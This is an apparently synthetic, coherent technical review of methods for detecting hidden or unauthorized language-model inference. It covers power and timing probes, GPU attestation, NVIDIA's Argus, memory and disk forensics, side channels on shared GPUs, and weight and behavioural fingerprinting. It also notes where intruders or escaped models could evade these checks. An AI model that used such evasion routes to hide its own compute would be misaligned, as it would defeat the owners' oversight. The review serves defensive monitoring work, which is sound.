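Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, so 1 − h is the share that remains. γ allows for hidden work in a faster number format. E is the amount of hidden work that could fit within the uncertainty about energy use. It grows with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used.

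When the inspector also knows the number format of the declared work, the worst case on an A100 is at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity. This figure can exceed 1 because capacity refers to the declared format, which is slower. An experiment with pairs of runs that used the same energy showed that at least 0.41 times capacity is achievable. Power alone is therefore weak evidence about a machine that is supposed to be busy.

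A power meter works better on a machine that is supposed to be idle. With no declared work, the only uncertainty left is in the idle power, and the researchers estimate that uncertainty at 41 W. With their energy figure for real language-model layers, about 2.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, their formula gives a hidden share of about 5%.

Five per cent of one GPU is very little for training but not so little for a chatbot, because decode for a single user needs only about half a per cent of an H200's peak arithmetic rate. A limit on operations is therefore the wrong measure for inference. Power draw in watts is more useful. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 W in these tests, well below what Ma and colleagues measured during decode on an H200. An owner who knows a particular GPU's idle range could look for readings above it.

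### Puzzles with a deadline

Monfared and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption, that neither the computer nor the GPU's firmware can be trusted. They time the GPU on a puzzle instead of reading telemetry. A separate computer sends the puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If another program is using the same parts of the GPU, the answer arrives late.

They built three puzzles that test computing speed. One is a search for a hash below a target, as in cryptocurrency mining. Another is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before. The third is a multiplication of large matrices, which uses the same specialised units as a language model. The separate computer averages the response times and compares them with a limit:

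average time per round ≤ 1 ÷ required rounds per second

The fourth puzzle tests memory. The owner fills much of the GPU's memory with random data, which nobody can compress. At unpredictable moments, the other computer asks for a hash that depends on that data and on a new random number. If another program has pushed the data out into the machine's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection:

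extra delay ≈ amount of data to fetch ÷ speed of the connection

This study tested language models doing inference, unlike the studies of hidden training. On a T4, a modest data-centre GPU, hash puzzles took longer when a 1.1-billion-parameter model was running beside them, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. On an H100, the researchers filled 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory instead of on the GPU, a difference that is easy to measure even over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit beside the data, so it pushed part of the data out and caused a visible delay.

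This is direct evidence that inference affects response times, which an untrusted machine cannot simply report as normal. But the method is not yet a working detector. Monfared and colleagues show that the response times differ, but they set no thresholds and give no false-positive or false-negative rates. The method also reacts to any program that competes for the GPU, so a game could delay a response as easily as a chatbot could. Loading 60 GB of data onto an 80 GB card leaves about 20 GB free, so an owner who wants to rule out smaller models would have to fill more of the memory.

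The computing puzzles run continuously, draw power and slow down legitimate work. The memory puzzle uses hardly any power because it runs only now and then, but its data occupies memory that other programs may need. Neither drawback matters much on a GPU that should be idle, so the method suits spare machines and those left unused overnight.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues object that the probes run on the suspect's own hardware. This criticism is fair when the suspect owns the data centre and has plenty of other equipment. It is weaker when the suspect is an intruder on one computer, because the owner would notice the answers stop if the intruder blocked the probes.

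### What attestation proves

Attestation lets a chip prove what state it is in. In NVIDIA's version, the GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a key that can be traced to the GPU's manufacture. A remote service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. An intruder with full control of the operating system cannot forge the signature without the key.

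NVIDIA includes this check in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The check runs daily or on demand, but only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service also collects power, temperature and utilization, and can alert the owner to unusual values.

Attestation, which verifies the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration, is more trustworthy than the power and utilization readings. Those readings come from what NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* calls an "in-band" agent, a program running on the monitored machine, so they are still unreliable if that machine can't be trusted. A successful attestation also provides little information about what the GPU is doing, because an intruder can run a stolen language model on a genuine GPU without altering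 its firmware.

Attesting the workload itself would be more useful, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies this as still needing research and development on AI chips. The H100 has some of the necessary parts, including keys fused into the chip and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. Its reports also depend on the CPU's protected environment. Intel recommends attesting the two environments together because the GPU's relies on the CPU's to establish trust.

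Signed telemetry would address the objection about false readings more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp call for research on it, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that even an attested reading of the GPU's clock speed is not currently deployable. Monfared and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole approach because researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments that attestation relies on. Some of those attacks need physical access to the machine, which a remote intruder lacks.

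Even if the technology improves, it will work only on machines where someone has turned it on. NVIDIA describes its monitoring service as optional and says its GPUs contain no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA therefore can't use the service to look for a stolen model on the machines of customers who haven't signed up.

### A separate processor on the network card

Some servers have a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. In April 2025, NVIDIA introduced DOCA Argus, security software for its version of this card, BlueField (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia introduces DOCA Argus to bring real-time threat detection to AI infrastructure*, 2025). Argus runs on the card and reads the server's main memory directly through the hardware. It doesn't need a monitoring program on the server, which an intruder could switch off.

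Unlike Google's memory scans, Argus doesn't need a hypervisor. It finds the operating system's records in memory and uses them to list what the server is doing. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the list includes running programs, the commands that started them, the files they open, their network connections and how much each program uses the GPU.

Argus is much more useful than a power reading for finding a hidden model, because it can identify the program using a GPU, while a probe can show only that the GPU is busy. NVIDIA lists "AI workload discovery" among its uses. For this purpose, Argus reports hashes of container images, the packages in which companies often install AI software, and other systems compare the hashes with public and private collections. This should work well for a standard package. A model that an intruder installed by hand would have no such package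 to look up, although its program and GPU use could still appear in the list.

Argus has a narrower trust problem than ordinary telemetry, but an intruder who fully controls the server's operating system may still be able to alter the records Argus reads. NVIDIA's guide describes what Argus can report but gives no detection rate for intruders who try to interfere. The service also needs a BlueField-3 card or newer and supports only Linux servers, so it suits data centres but not the office and gaming computers that can now run fairly capable models.

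Argus also offers a software counterpart to the signature check. An owner can supply hashes of the approved programs and libraries, and Argus can compare what runs against them. The list would not cover a model's weights, which an approved program can load as data, but the record of opened files might show where the weights came from.

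## Memory contents and side channels that reveal which model is running

An approved program can load any weights, so a list of running programs does not always reveal which model is in use. The program's memory is more informative, because the weights, the prompt and the answer must be in it while the model runs. Researchers have rebuilt whole models from copies of a computer's memory. Others have identified models on a shared GPU without reading its memory, though mostly by choosing from a short list of known models.

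### What memory holds while a model runs

Weights usually take up most of the space. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, counted 291 blocks of numbers, called tensors, in Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 6.7 billion weights. That count follows from the model's design, which has 32 identical layers with nine tensors each and three more tensors outside the layers:

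32 × 9 + 3 = 291

These tensors take up 13.4 GB at 16 bits per weight and stay in GPU memory unchanged until the program unloads the model. Their size alone is weak evidence of a model, since games also fill GPU memory with gigabytes of images, but a game is unlikely to contain 32 sets of the same nine shapes.

The key-value cache sits beside the weights, holds entries for individual tokens, and changes with each new token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the cache from a single layer is enough to recover a user's prompt. An owner who copied GPU memory while an intruder's model was working might therefore be able to read the intruder's prompts.

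This would be harder with some newer models. Some of their layers replace the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers into which the model mixes each new token, and no entry in the block belongs to a particular word. The block still retains a good deal of information, and Fu and colleagues could predict private facts from an earlier conversation using a small, noisy part of it.

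Main memory contains the inference program's code and a lot of readable text, including prompts, answers and prompt templates (the fixed text that separates a user's words from the model's). *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) suggests searching a copy of memory for these templates and for the messages programs produce when they load a model. The search can reveal conversations the program never saved to disk.

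*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The cache and other working data on the GPU come first, because the next request may overwrite them, and main memory comes second. Many owners would start by turning off a suspicious machine, which destroys both.

### What local model programs leave on disk

Murtuza tested Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models on one's own computer. Each ran on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines. Murtuza copied the disk before installation, entered ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched a second copy of the disk for the conversation.

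| Program | Recovered from disk | Not recovered from these records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and answers, with times and the model's name | Nothing |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at the command line | Answers, and prompts sent by other software |
| llama.cpp | The commands that started it, with any prompt they contained | Prompts typed during an interactive session |

These records can last much longer than anything in memory. LM Studio keeps conversations on disk until somebody deletes them, whereas an interactive llama.cpp conversation may exist only in memory and be lost when the program closes. Murtuza also captured memory during the chats, but the recovery rates cover only data on the disk.

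The gap in Ollama's history matters because an AI agent or malware running unauthorized inference would normally send prompts through Ollama's software interface instead of typing them. Ollama's server log can still show when those requests arrived, and may include their text if detailed logging was on. LM Studio keeps a separate record of requests from other software.

Murtuza considered a suspect whose computer the police or an employer had seized, and assumed that the suspect had not used advanced methods to hide evidence. An intruder with full control of a machine could delete or alter these files. But an owner who never installed a language model has an easier job than Murtuza's examiner, because finding the program at all is suspicious, even without reconstructing the conversation. Windows also keeps its own records of which programs have run, and these may survive after someone deletes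 the program's logs.

The three programs are common on personal computers, but a server is more likely to run a program such as vLLM, which Murtuza did not test. The tested versions also date from August 2025, and developers often change where these programs store data.

### Rebuilding a model from memory

Identifying the model that was running is harder when only a copy of memory is available. A GPU stores weights one after another without labels, so its memory alone doesn't show where one tensor ends and the next begins. That information is in main memory, in the data structures of the program that loaded the model.

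*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that recovers models from main memory and GPU memory together. AiP finds the object in main memory that represents the whole model, then follows its links to the individual layers and from there to the weights on the GPU. The researchers tested it on five types of model in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building neural networks. AiP rebuilt all 30 models, and each scored exactly as well on its test data as the original.

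They copied memory 10 to 120 seconds after using each model, and GPU memory immediately afterwards. A model therefore remains recoverable for at least two minutes after its last answer, but they did not measure how long the weights survive once the program closes. Recovering a PyTorch model took one to eleven minutes. Recovering a TensorFlow model took up to six hours, which would be fast enough for an investigation but far too slow for routine monitoring.

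The models were image classifiers and programs that judge whether a film review is positive. The largest had 94.6 million weights, while the Qwen model described earlier has 27 billion, nearly 300 times as many. The group's later tool, ZEN, worked on language models with up to 8 billion weights.

ZEN tries to identify which known model an unknown one derives from. It compares both the design (the number, type and shape of the layers and how they connect) and the Python code that implements it. Llama 3 scored 0.99 out of 1 against Llama 2 on design and 0.62 on code. Against the six other models in ZEN's library, it scored 0.43 to 0.54 on design and at most 0.03 on code. Comparing code therefore separated the right match from the wrong ones much better than comparing design.

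ZEN chose the correct parent for all 21 models in the test, including one in which 83% of the functions differed from the parent's. But seven of the 21 were the library's own models, and the other 14 were altered versions of models in the library. The test therefore did not show what ZEN does with a model whose parent is not in the library. ZEN picks the best match among library models that share at least one identical function with the unknown model, so it might name a wrong parent that only weakly resembles it.

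ZEN also does not use the values of the weights, so it would not distinguish two models with the same design and code but different training, such as an open model and a copy that someone has retrained to help with hacking. Telling those apart requires comparing the weights.

Some practical limits matter more to an owner than the score of 21 out of 21. ZEN reads only Python programs, whereas llama.cpp, which Ollama and LM Studio use to run models, is written in C and C++. Oygenblik and colleagues think they could extend the method, but this would take considerable engineering. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* concludes more generally that interpreting AI frameworks' data in copies of main memory is not yet well supported. Both of Oygenblik's tools also need a complete, untampered copy of memory, so the copying must happen where the intruder can't interfere. A hypervisor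 might provide that, as it does when Google scans virtual machines for miners.

### Data left behind by earlier programs

GPUs have sometimes kept data after the program that used it finished. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes earlier research that found leaks from several kinds of memory on NVIDIA GPUs. In one case, researchers could use the colours left in GPU memory to infer which website someone had visited. The paper's own experiments recovered images from GPU memory without any record there of how the images were stored.

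In 2024, researchers disclosed a similar flaw, LeftoverLocals, in some GPUs. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small working area, between kernels. According to slides from a March 2026 talk at SoCal Linux Expo, an open-source software conference, each language model query leaked 181 MB, enough for another program on the same GPU to reconstruct the model's answers.

The GPU's driver can prevent this by overwriting the memory with zeros before another program can use it. But in 2026 the speaker advised operators to automate this clearing and not to rely on a cloud company's default settings, which suggests that some machines don't do it.

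An investigator cannot count on finding such leftovers, because on a machine that clears its memory properly, an intruder's model leaves nothing on the GPU after it stops. The flaw also exposed working data, not a complete set of weights, so it was more useful for reading a conversation than for identifying a model.

### Identifying a neighbour's model on a shared GPU

Cloud companies often let several customers, called tenants, share one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own computing units and memory. One tenant cannot read another's memory but can still detect some effects of the other's work.

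Fu and colleagues' paper on recurrent state briefly describes four earlier projects in which one tenant could tell which model, or what kind of workload, another was running. The table shows what each attacker could observe. None could read the victim's memory directly.

| Work | What the neighbour could observe | What it identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energon | Power and temperature of the whole GPU | Model family, with 89% average accuracy for language models |
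| Veiled Pathways | Data traffic on the link between the GPU and the computer | Which language model was running |
| Behind Bars | Delays in the neighbour's own memory operations | Which language model was running, and roughly how long its prompts and answers were |
| GhostAccess | Effects of GPU memory writes on the main processor's cache | AI workloads, including language models, with over 99% accuracy |

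In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) assumed that the neighbour had an account without administrator rights. MIG divides a GPU's memory and computing units, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip. The researchers recorded power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while a model ran continuously, and made 100 recordings for each model.

The candidates were eight language models from four families, with up to about 3 billion parameters each. A classifier identified the correct family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. Four of the eight models belonged to one family, T5, so always guessing "T5" would have been right half the time. Within the T5 and Meta families, the classifier distinguished the individual models perfectly. For eight image-recognition models, the average accuracy in identifying the family was 85%.

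Running a second heavy task on the GPU hardly affected these results. In one test with large matrix multiplications in the background, the classifier still identified the model's family 89% of the time. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues only tested which model was running, not whether power and temperature could show that a model was running at all.

Their language models also differ from most chatbots in having an encoder, which reads the input, and a separate decoder, which writes the output. In a small model that the researchers built, power rose in steps as the decoder wrote each word, because it had more text to process each time. A modern chatbot usually avoids most of this repeated work by keeping earlier results in its key-value cache, which would probably make the steps much less distinct.

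*Veiled Pathways* found leaks outside a GPU's main computing units, through changes in memory speed and the use of three built-in units that process video and images. Fu and colleagues report that a tenant in one MIG partition could identify a language model in another using only NVML's readings of traffic on the GPU's link to the rest of the computer.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues used memory timing instead of telemetry. They ran their own program in one MIG partition of an H100 and found that some of its memory operations slowed down when a program in another partition launched a kernel. Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, as do prefill and decode, so the timing could help to identify the model and estimate how many tokens it had read and written. The slowdown occurred even though NVIDIA presents MIG as a barrier against leaks through the cache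 that these operations use.

The 99% for GhostAccess can't be compared directly with Energon's 89%, because Fu and colleagues do not give the number of candidate workloads. Scoring 99% is far easier with ten candidates than with thousands.

In their own experiment, Fu and colleagues used an account without special rights to read the whole-GPU power of an A100 divided with MIG while a model in another partition answered harmless questions. From the readings, they could infer the age of the person whose writing the model had processed earlier. They knew the model beforehand, and the method needed many repeated requests and careful calibration, so an owner could not easily use it to learn what an unknown model was doing. Still, the result gives cloud companies a good reason to restrict power readings.

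### Magnetic and electromagnetic signals

Someone close to a GPU can also measure the fields it produces. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that used these fields to recover information about neural networks. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (Maia et al., 2022) used magnetic signals. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng et al., 2026) used electromagnetic signals over longer distances and won a distinguished paper award at NDSS, a computer security conference. Four of its five researchers had also built MagTracer, the magnetic detector for cryptocurrency miners.

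Both studies tried to recover a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. This can be done without choosing from a list of complete models, so in principle it could describe a model that nobody had recorded. But many models share an architecture. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both have 291 tensors, and retraining a model usually leaves its architecture unchanged. Readings from a magnetic sensor might therefore suggest that a GPU was running something from the Llama family, but they probably couldn't distinguish an approved version from a retrained one.

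These studies assume an attacker who is near the machine but has no access to its software. The machine's owner could put a sensor in the same place. The methods would be most useful where the owner no longer trusts the computer's own reports, because otherwise inspecting the program is much easier than inferring the model's layers from a magnetic field.

### From a neighbour's position to an owner's

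The neighbour studies are good evidence that different language models leave different physical traces during inference. They are closer to the problem of unauthorized inference than the research on hidden training is, but they cover only part of it. Identifying which model from a known list is running is easier than noticing an unknown model among games, simulations and ordinary software.

The effect of a limited list is easy to calculate:

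share of models named correctly = share on the list × accuracy for listed models

If the classifier's list includes half the models that intruders use and it correctly identifies 89% of those, it identifies fewer than 45% of all the models they use. A classifier that must choose from its list will also misname every model missing from it. Adding an "unknown" category would help, but the classifier would need testing on models it had never seen.

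A list may still work fairly well for malware that uses popular open-weight models, because defenders can download the same models and record them in advance. It would work much less well for a proprietary model that had escaped its developer, because only the developer could make the recording. The developer might also be reluctant to share it, since it could help an attacker recognise the model on a rented GPU.

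The owner of a whole machine rarely needs these side channels, because the running programs, the disk and the memory all give more specific evidence than power or timing. The neighbour studies are more relevant to cloud operators, who may not be allowed to read a customer's memory but can measure the GPU's power. An operator should be able to do at least as well as the neighbour in Chaudhuri and colleagues' study, and also knows which customer is using each partition. The operator could check whether a GPU's behaviour fits the model that a customer has declared. The remaining difficulty is that a hidden model may be idle most of the time, whereas the models in that study worked continuously.

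### When privacy protections hide the model

Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the company that hosts it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and since the H100, NVIDIA has offered a similar protected environment on its GPUs. A hospital, for example, can run a model on patient records in the cloud without giving the cloud company access to them.

The same protection stops the cloud company from looking for a stolen model. ZEN assumes that encryption does not prevent it from getting a readable copy of memory. Google's scans for miners already exclude virtual machines with encrypted memory. AiP's developers say it would still work on a copy taken from inside a protected environment, but such a copy is difficult to obtain.

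A cloud company cannot scan a customer's protected virtual machine from outside. If an intruder breaks into the machine, the customer can still search it from the inside. If the customer rented the machine to run a stolen model, no innocent party has access to the inside, so the cloud company has to rely on evidence such as payment details, network traffic and power use.

Protecting tenants from one another can reduce even that evidence. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA said that telemetry should be disabled for security-sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. Disabling telemetry prevents a neighbouring tenant from reading the GPU's power, but if it is disabled for everyone, the operator also loses the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on.

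Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a less drastic solution, in which only administrators can read the power and temperature sensors, while tenants can still see utilization and memory use. Linux similarly restricted access to CPU power readings after researchers used them to recover encryption keys. For detecting unauthorized inference, this seems clearly better than turning the sensors off, because the operator can still read them but a neighbouring tenant cannot. It would not stop the attack in *Behind Bars*, which uses timing instead of sensors. Gu and colleagues could not test whether confidential computing stops that attack, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combines confidential computing with MIG.

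## Identifying model weights by files and fingerprints

Power readings and timing can at best suggest which of a few known models is running. An owner who finds the weight file can identify the model much more reliably. If the file is identical to a known model's file, a simple calculation will show it. If someone has retrained, merged or quantized the model, the owner needs a fingerprint, which tolerates such changes but may match the wrong model.

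### Exact copies

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Identical files always produce the same number, and the chance that two different files do so by accident is negligible. Someone with a list of hashes of known models can therefore recognise an exact copy, even if it has been renamed, in about the time it takes to read the file. At 500 MB per second, the full 55.6 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B would take just under two minutes.

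Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of one model have different hashes, and a model retrained even briefly will match nothing on the list of known hashes. Keeping the list complete would also be a lot of work. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms such as Hugging Face now offer hundreds of thousands of language models, and that many altered versions never appear on a public platform.

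This sensitivity helps when the owner knows which model should be on the machine. If the hash of the approved file changes, someone has altered or replaced it. A list of approved weight files would complement the list of approved programs that NVIDIA's Argus can use.

### File formats and sizes

A file that matches nothing on a list may still be recognisable as a model. Files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, begin with the letters "GGUF" and a description of the contents. Safetensors files, also common, begin with a list of every tensor's name, shape and number format. A search for these markers would find models whatever their files were called.

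File size is a weaker clue, but checking it requires no knowledge of file formats. Few files on an office computer are as large as 17 GB, and most of those are videos, games, backups or virtual machine disks.

These checks can show that a file holds a model, but they can't reliably identify it. A GGUF file often includes the model's name, but anyone can edit that name, and the list of tensors shows only the architecture. To tell which model a changed file came from, the owner has to examine the weights.

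### Fingerprints computed from weights

Research on fingerprints grew mainly out of copyright disputes, in which a developer suspects that somebody has taken its model and claimed to have trained a new one. *SoK*, a review of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), reports, for example, that fingerprinting helped to show that a group of Stanford students had copied a model called MiniCPM. In such disputes the suspicious model is already known, and the review explicitly excludes the problem of finding it.

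A fingerprint therefore can't find a hidden model, but it can help identify one that a disk search has found. The machine's owner then has access to the weights, an advantage over most copyright investigators. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that investigators rarely have this access, because a model in use usually runs behind an online service.

HuRef (2024) and REEF (2025) are two early methods for identifying language models. HuRef treats a model's weights as a single vector with billions of dimensions. Later training changes the vector's direction very little, as *ImF* (2025) explains. HuRef also multiplies certain weight matrices together, which gives results that don't depend on the order in which the model stores its weights. REEF gives two models the same prompts and compares the patterns of numbers inside them as they process the text. Like HuRef, it needs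 the weights, but the owner also has to run the suspicious model.

Newer methods look for other lasting traces. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes GhostSpec, which reduces products of attention matrices to a compact fingerprint. *SeedPrints* uses small biases left by the random numbers that fill a model before training starts. These biases remain measurable throughout training, so the method can distinguish models that started from different random numbers.

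### How AWM compares two models

HuRef's developers later improved on it with AWM, which they tested on 150 pairs of models (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). AWM uses only each model's word embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token, and its query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

Two related models may store the same information in a different order, so AWM lines them up first. Using the tokens in both vocabularies, it pairs each column of one model's embeddings with the most similar column of the other's. About 100 shared tokens are enough.

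AWM then compares the query matrices of the two models layer by layer, and does the same with the key matrices. For two corresponding matrices X and Y, the formula is:

similarity = H(X, Y) ÷ √(H(X, X) × H(Y, Y))

To calculate H, AWM makes a table for each matrix showing how similar every row is to every other row. H measures how closely the two tables vary together. The result works much like a correlation coefficient, with 1 for tables that have the same pattern and about 0 for unrelated ones. The final score averages the results over all layers, ignoring minus signs:

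score = sum of query and key similarities ÷ (2 × number of layers)

Comparing the relations between rows makes the score less sensitive to changes in individual weights. Rewriting a model can change many of its weights without changing its outputs. Zeng and colleagues applied four kinds of rewriting to five models, and every rewritten model still scored 100% against its original.

The main test had 60 pairs in which one model descended from the other, and 90 pairs of unrelated models. The related pairs covered six kinds of change, including ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), the addition of image or audio abilities, and pruning, which removes part of a model. AWM separated all the related pairs from all the unrelated ones. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5%, between two versions of the OpenLLaMA model.

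Most related pairs scored far higher than that. Sixteen descendants of Llama 2 scored between 96.6% and 99.99%. One of the hardest cases was a Qwen model that its developer had trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens of code and other text. Zeng and colleagues report its result in standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs, which converts to a score of about 38%. HuRef could not distinguish this model from an unrelated one. The lowest score in the test, for a small model pruned from Llama 3, converts to just under 4%.

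This is strong evidence that AWM can recognise a descendant, but the test was too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. The true rate could be as high as about 3% even though the test found no false matches among 90 pairs, which came from only 20 models. An owner could allow for this by requiring a score of at least 10%, which would have missed only one of the 60 related pairs.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test AWM on quantized models, which is a significant gap because quantized copies are common. AWM would probably work on them too, since it tolerates trillions of tokens of further training and quantization changes each weight only slightly.

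### Fine-tuning, merging and quantization

Other weight-based methods have been tested on quantized models. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, LeaFBench, from seven base models and their descendants, 149 versions in all. They compared each version with 13 possible source models, for a total of 1,937 pairs. The table shows results for the four methods that need access to the weights. PDF measures how widely the attention weights in each layer spread around their average. Gradient, which the researchers adapted from an earlier method, measures how the model's weights would change in response to small disturbances.

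| Method | Related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, merged | AUC, quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuRef | 94% | 0.984 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| PDF | 99% | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REEF | 63% | 0.843 | 0.936 | 0.851 |
| Gradient | 37% | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.749 |

AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two methods that read the weights directly separated every quantized model from the unrelated ones. The two that must run the model did worse, perhaps because different models respond to the same prompts in partly similar ways.

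The results depend heavily on which models are tested. When Zeng and colleagues tried the same methods on their 150 pairs, which included more drastic changes, detection fell from 99% to 75% for PDF, from 94% to 87% for HuRef and from 63% to 30% for REEF.

REEF's scores can also differ widely between studies of the same models. Zeng and colleagues report 94% similarity between Llama 2 and the first LLaMA model, which Meta trained separately, while Zhang and colleagues report 15%. The two groups may have used different prompts or compared different layers, but someone accused of stealing a model because of such a score would have good reason to object.

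Zhang and colleagues' method is less precise than AWM but produces a much smaller fingerprint. It calculates one number for each weight matrix, which describes how quickly the matrix's largest eigenvalues (a standard measure of its structure) decrease. A typical model with 32 layers has seven such matrices per layer, so its fingerprint is 224 numbers long. Zhang and colleagues used these fingerprints to trace 128 models back to eight base models, and were right about 126.

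The test behind that score included only models that came from one of the eight, so it didn't show whether the method can reject a model unrelated to all of them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored 0.97 to 0.99 against the original, while unrelated models scored 0.60 to 0.92. A merged model scored only 0.80 to 0.87 against the three models that went into it, so no single threshold would accept all three sources and reject every unrelated model.

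*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that most methods either use a threshold chosen from experiments or name the most similar candidate, and neither approach guarantees a particular error rate. An owner with an unfamiliar file especially needs such a guarantee, because the file may not come from any known model.

Models that handle images as well as text may also be hard to identify. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight-based methods designed for language models were substantially limited in identifying them. But AWM recognised all ten multimodal models in its test. This may be because it only had to recognise the language model inside each one. Many multimodal models contain the same language model, so recognising it does not by itself identify the multimodal model.

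Even an excellent fingerprint can usually identify only a model's family, and not which version it is. With AWM, a chat model, a mathematics model and a financial model, all based on Llama 2, each scored over 99.9% against it. A version retrained to help with hacking would probably score about the same, so the owner should use a hash to check whether a file is the approved version.

### Questioning the model

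If the owner of a machine cannot read the weights, the remaining option is to send the model prompts and study its replies. For example, the owner might find an inference server on the company network but be unable to read its disk.

Some behavioural fingerprints are natural, meaning that they result from the model's ordinary training. LLMmap sends a set of prepared questions and uses a neural network to recognise the style of the replies. TRAP searches for an odd-looking prompt that makes the original model and its descendants give one particular answer, such as a chosen number. Other fingerprints are planted. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, then later sends that prompt to a suspicious model. (Shao and colleagues call planted fingerprints watermarks, while *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), another survey,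 uses "fingerprinting" for any method of verifying a model's identity or origin.)

Natural fingerprints are much less reliable than those computed from weights. Shao and colleagues tested four, which detected only 23 to 36% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. For quantized models, the four fingerprints' AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

One of the four, MET, still reached 89% accuracy, but accuracy can be misleading here because most pairs are unrelated. Each suspicious model normally belongs to one family, and no family supplies more than two of the 13 source models, so calling every pair unrelated would be right about 85% of the time.

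The four methods also generally did worse when the source was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. For Llama 3.1, MET's AUC was 0.80 with the instruction-following version as the source and 0.56 with the base version. Base models give more varied replies, so they have less of a pattern to recognise. TRAP is also slow, taking about three hours in a speed test on four models, compared with 50 seconds for HuRef.

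Planted fingerprints can be more distinctive, since the developer chooses the reply, but they may not last. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) says that fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and changes to the prompt can all weaken them. Its solution is to spread a code over the model's answers to ordinary questions, with enough redundancy to recover the code even if some answers change. A developer also has to plant the fingerprint before the model leaves its control, so the method can't help identify a model stolen before then.

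Researchers are also trying to make natural fingerprints more robust. *SetPrint* (2026) measures how a model's replies change when the prompt contains small typing errors. It uses four prompts and four misspelt versions of each, and collects ten replies to each of these 20 prompts, or 200 per model. *CircuitPrint* looks for signs of stable computations inside the model, because fine-tuning and merging disrupt more superficial patterns in its replies.

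Deliberate evasion is harder to assess, and Shao and colleagues consider it underexplored. They describe published attacks that evade particular fingerprints with little loss in output quality, though none was both highly effective and fast. Good results on ordinary fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

An owner who has the weight file has little reason to rely on behavioural methods. These methods are more useful to a developer who suspects that an online service is running a stolen model, because the developer can usually see only the service's replies.

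### Inferring the software and GPU from replies

Replies can also contain evidence about the system running the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1, but an A100 calculated 0.99999994 and an H100 0.99999905. Over the billions of operations in a language model, such differences can occasionally change a word.

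The researchers wrote prompts that were likely to reveal tiny differences. Some were yes-or-no questions, while others required the model to find a rare string of characters, retrieve a number from a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. They ran three models on 30 combinations of inference program, attention software (the code that computes attention) and GPU. They then trained a classifier to recognise each component.

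| Component | Options | Accuracy without randomness | Average accuracy with randomness | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference program | 4 | 100% | 76–80% | 25% |
| Attention software | 6 | 100% | 46–71% | 17% |
| GPU | 3 | 100% | 58–78% | 33% |

The classifier got perfect scores, with as few as 113 prompts, only when the model always chose the most probable next token. The system then gives the same replies every time, so the classifier only has to match them with a recording of the same system. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, which lowered accuracy even though the researchers collected 50 replies to each prompt. When the amount of randomness also differed from that in the training data, the classifier identified the GPU only 34 to 42% of the time, barely better than guessing.

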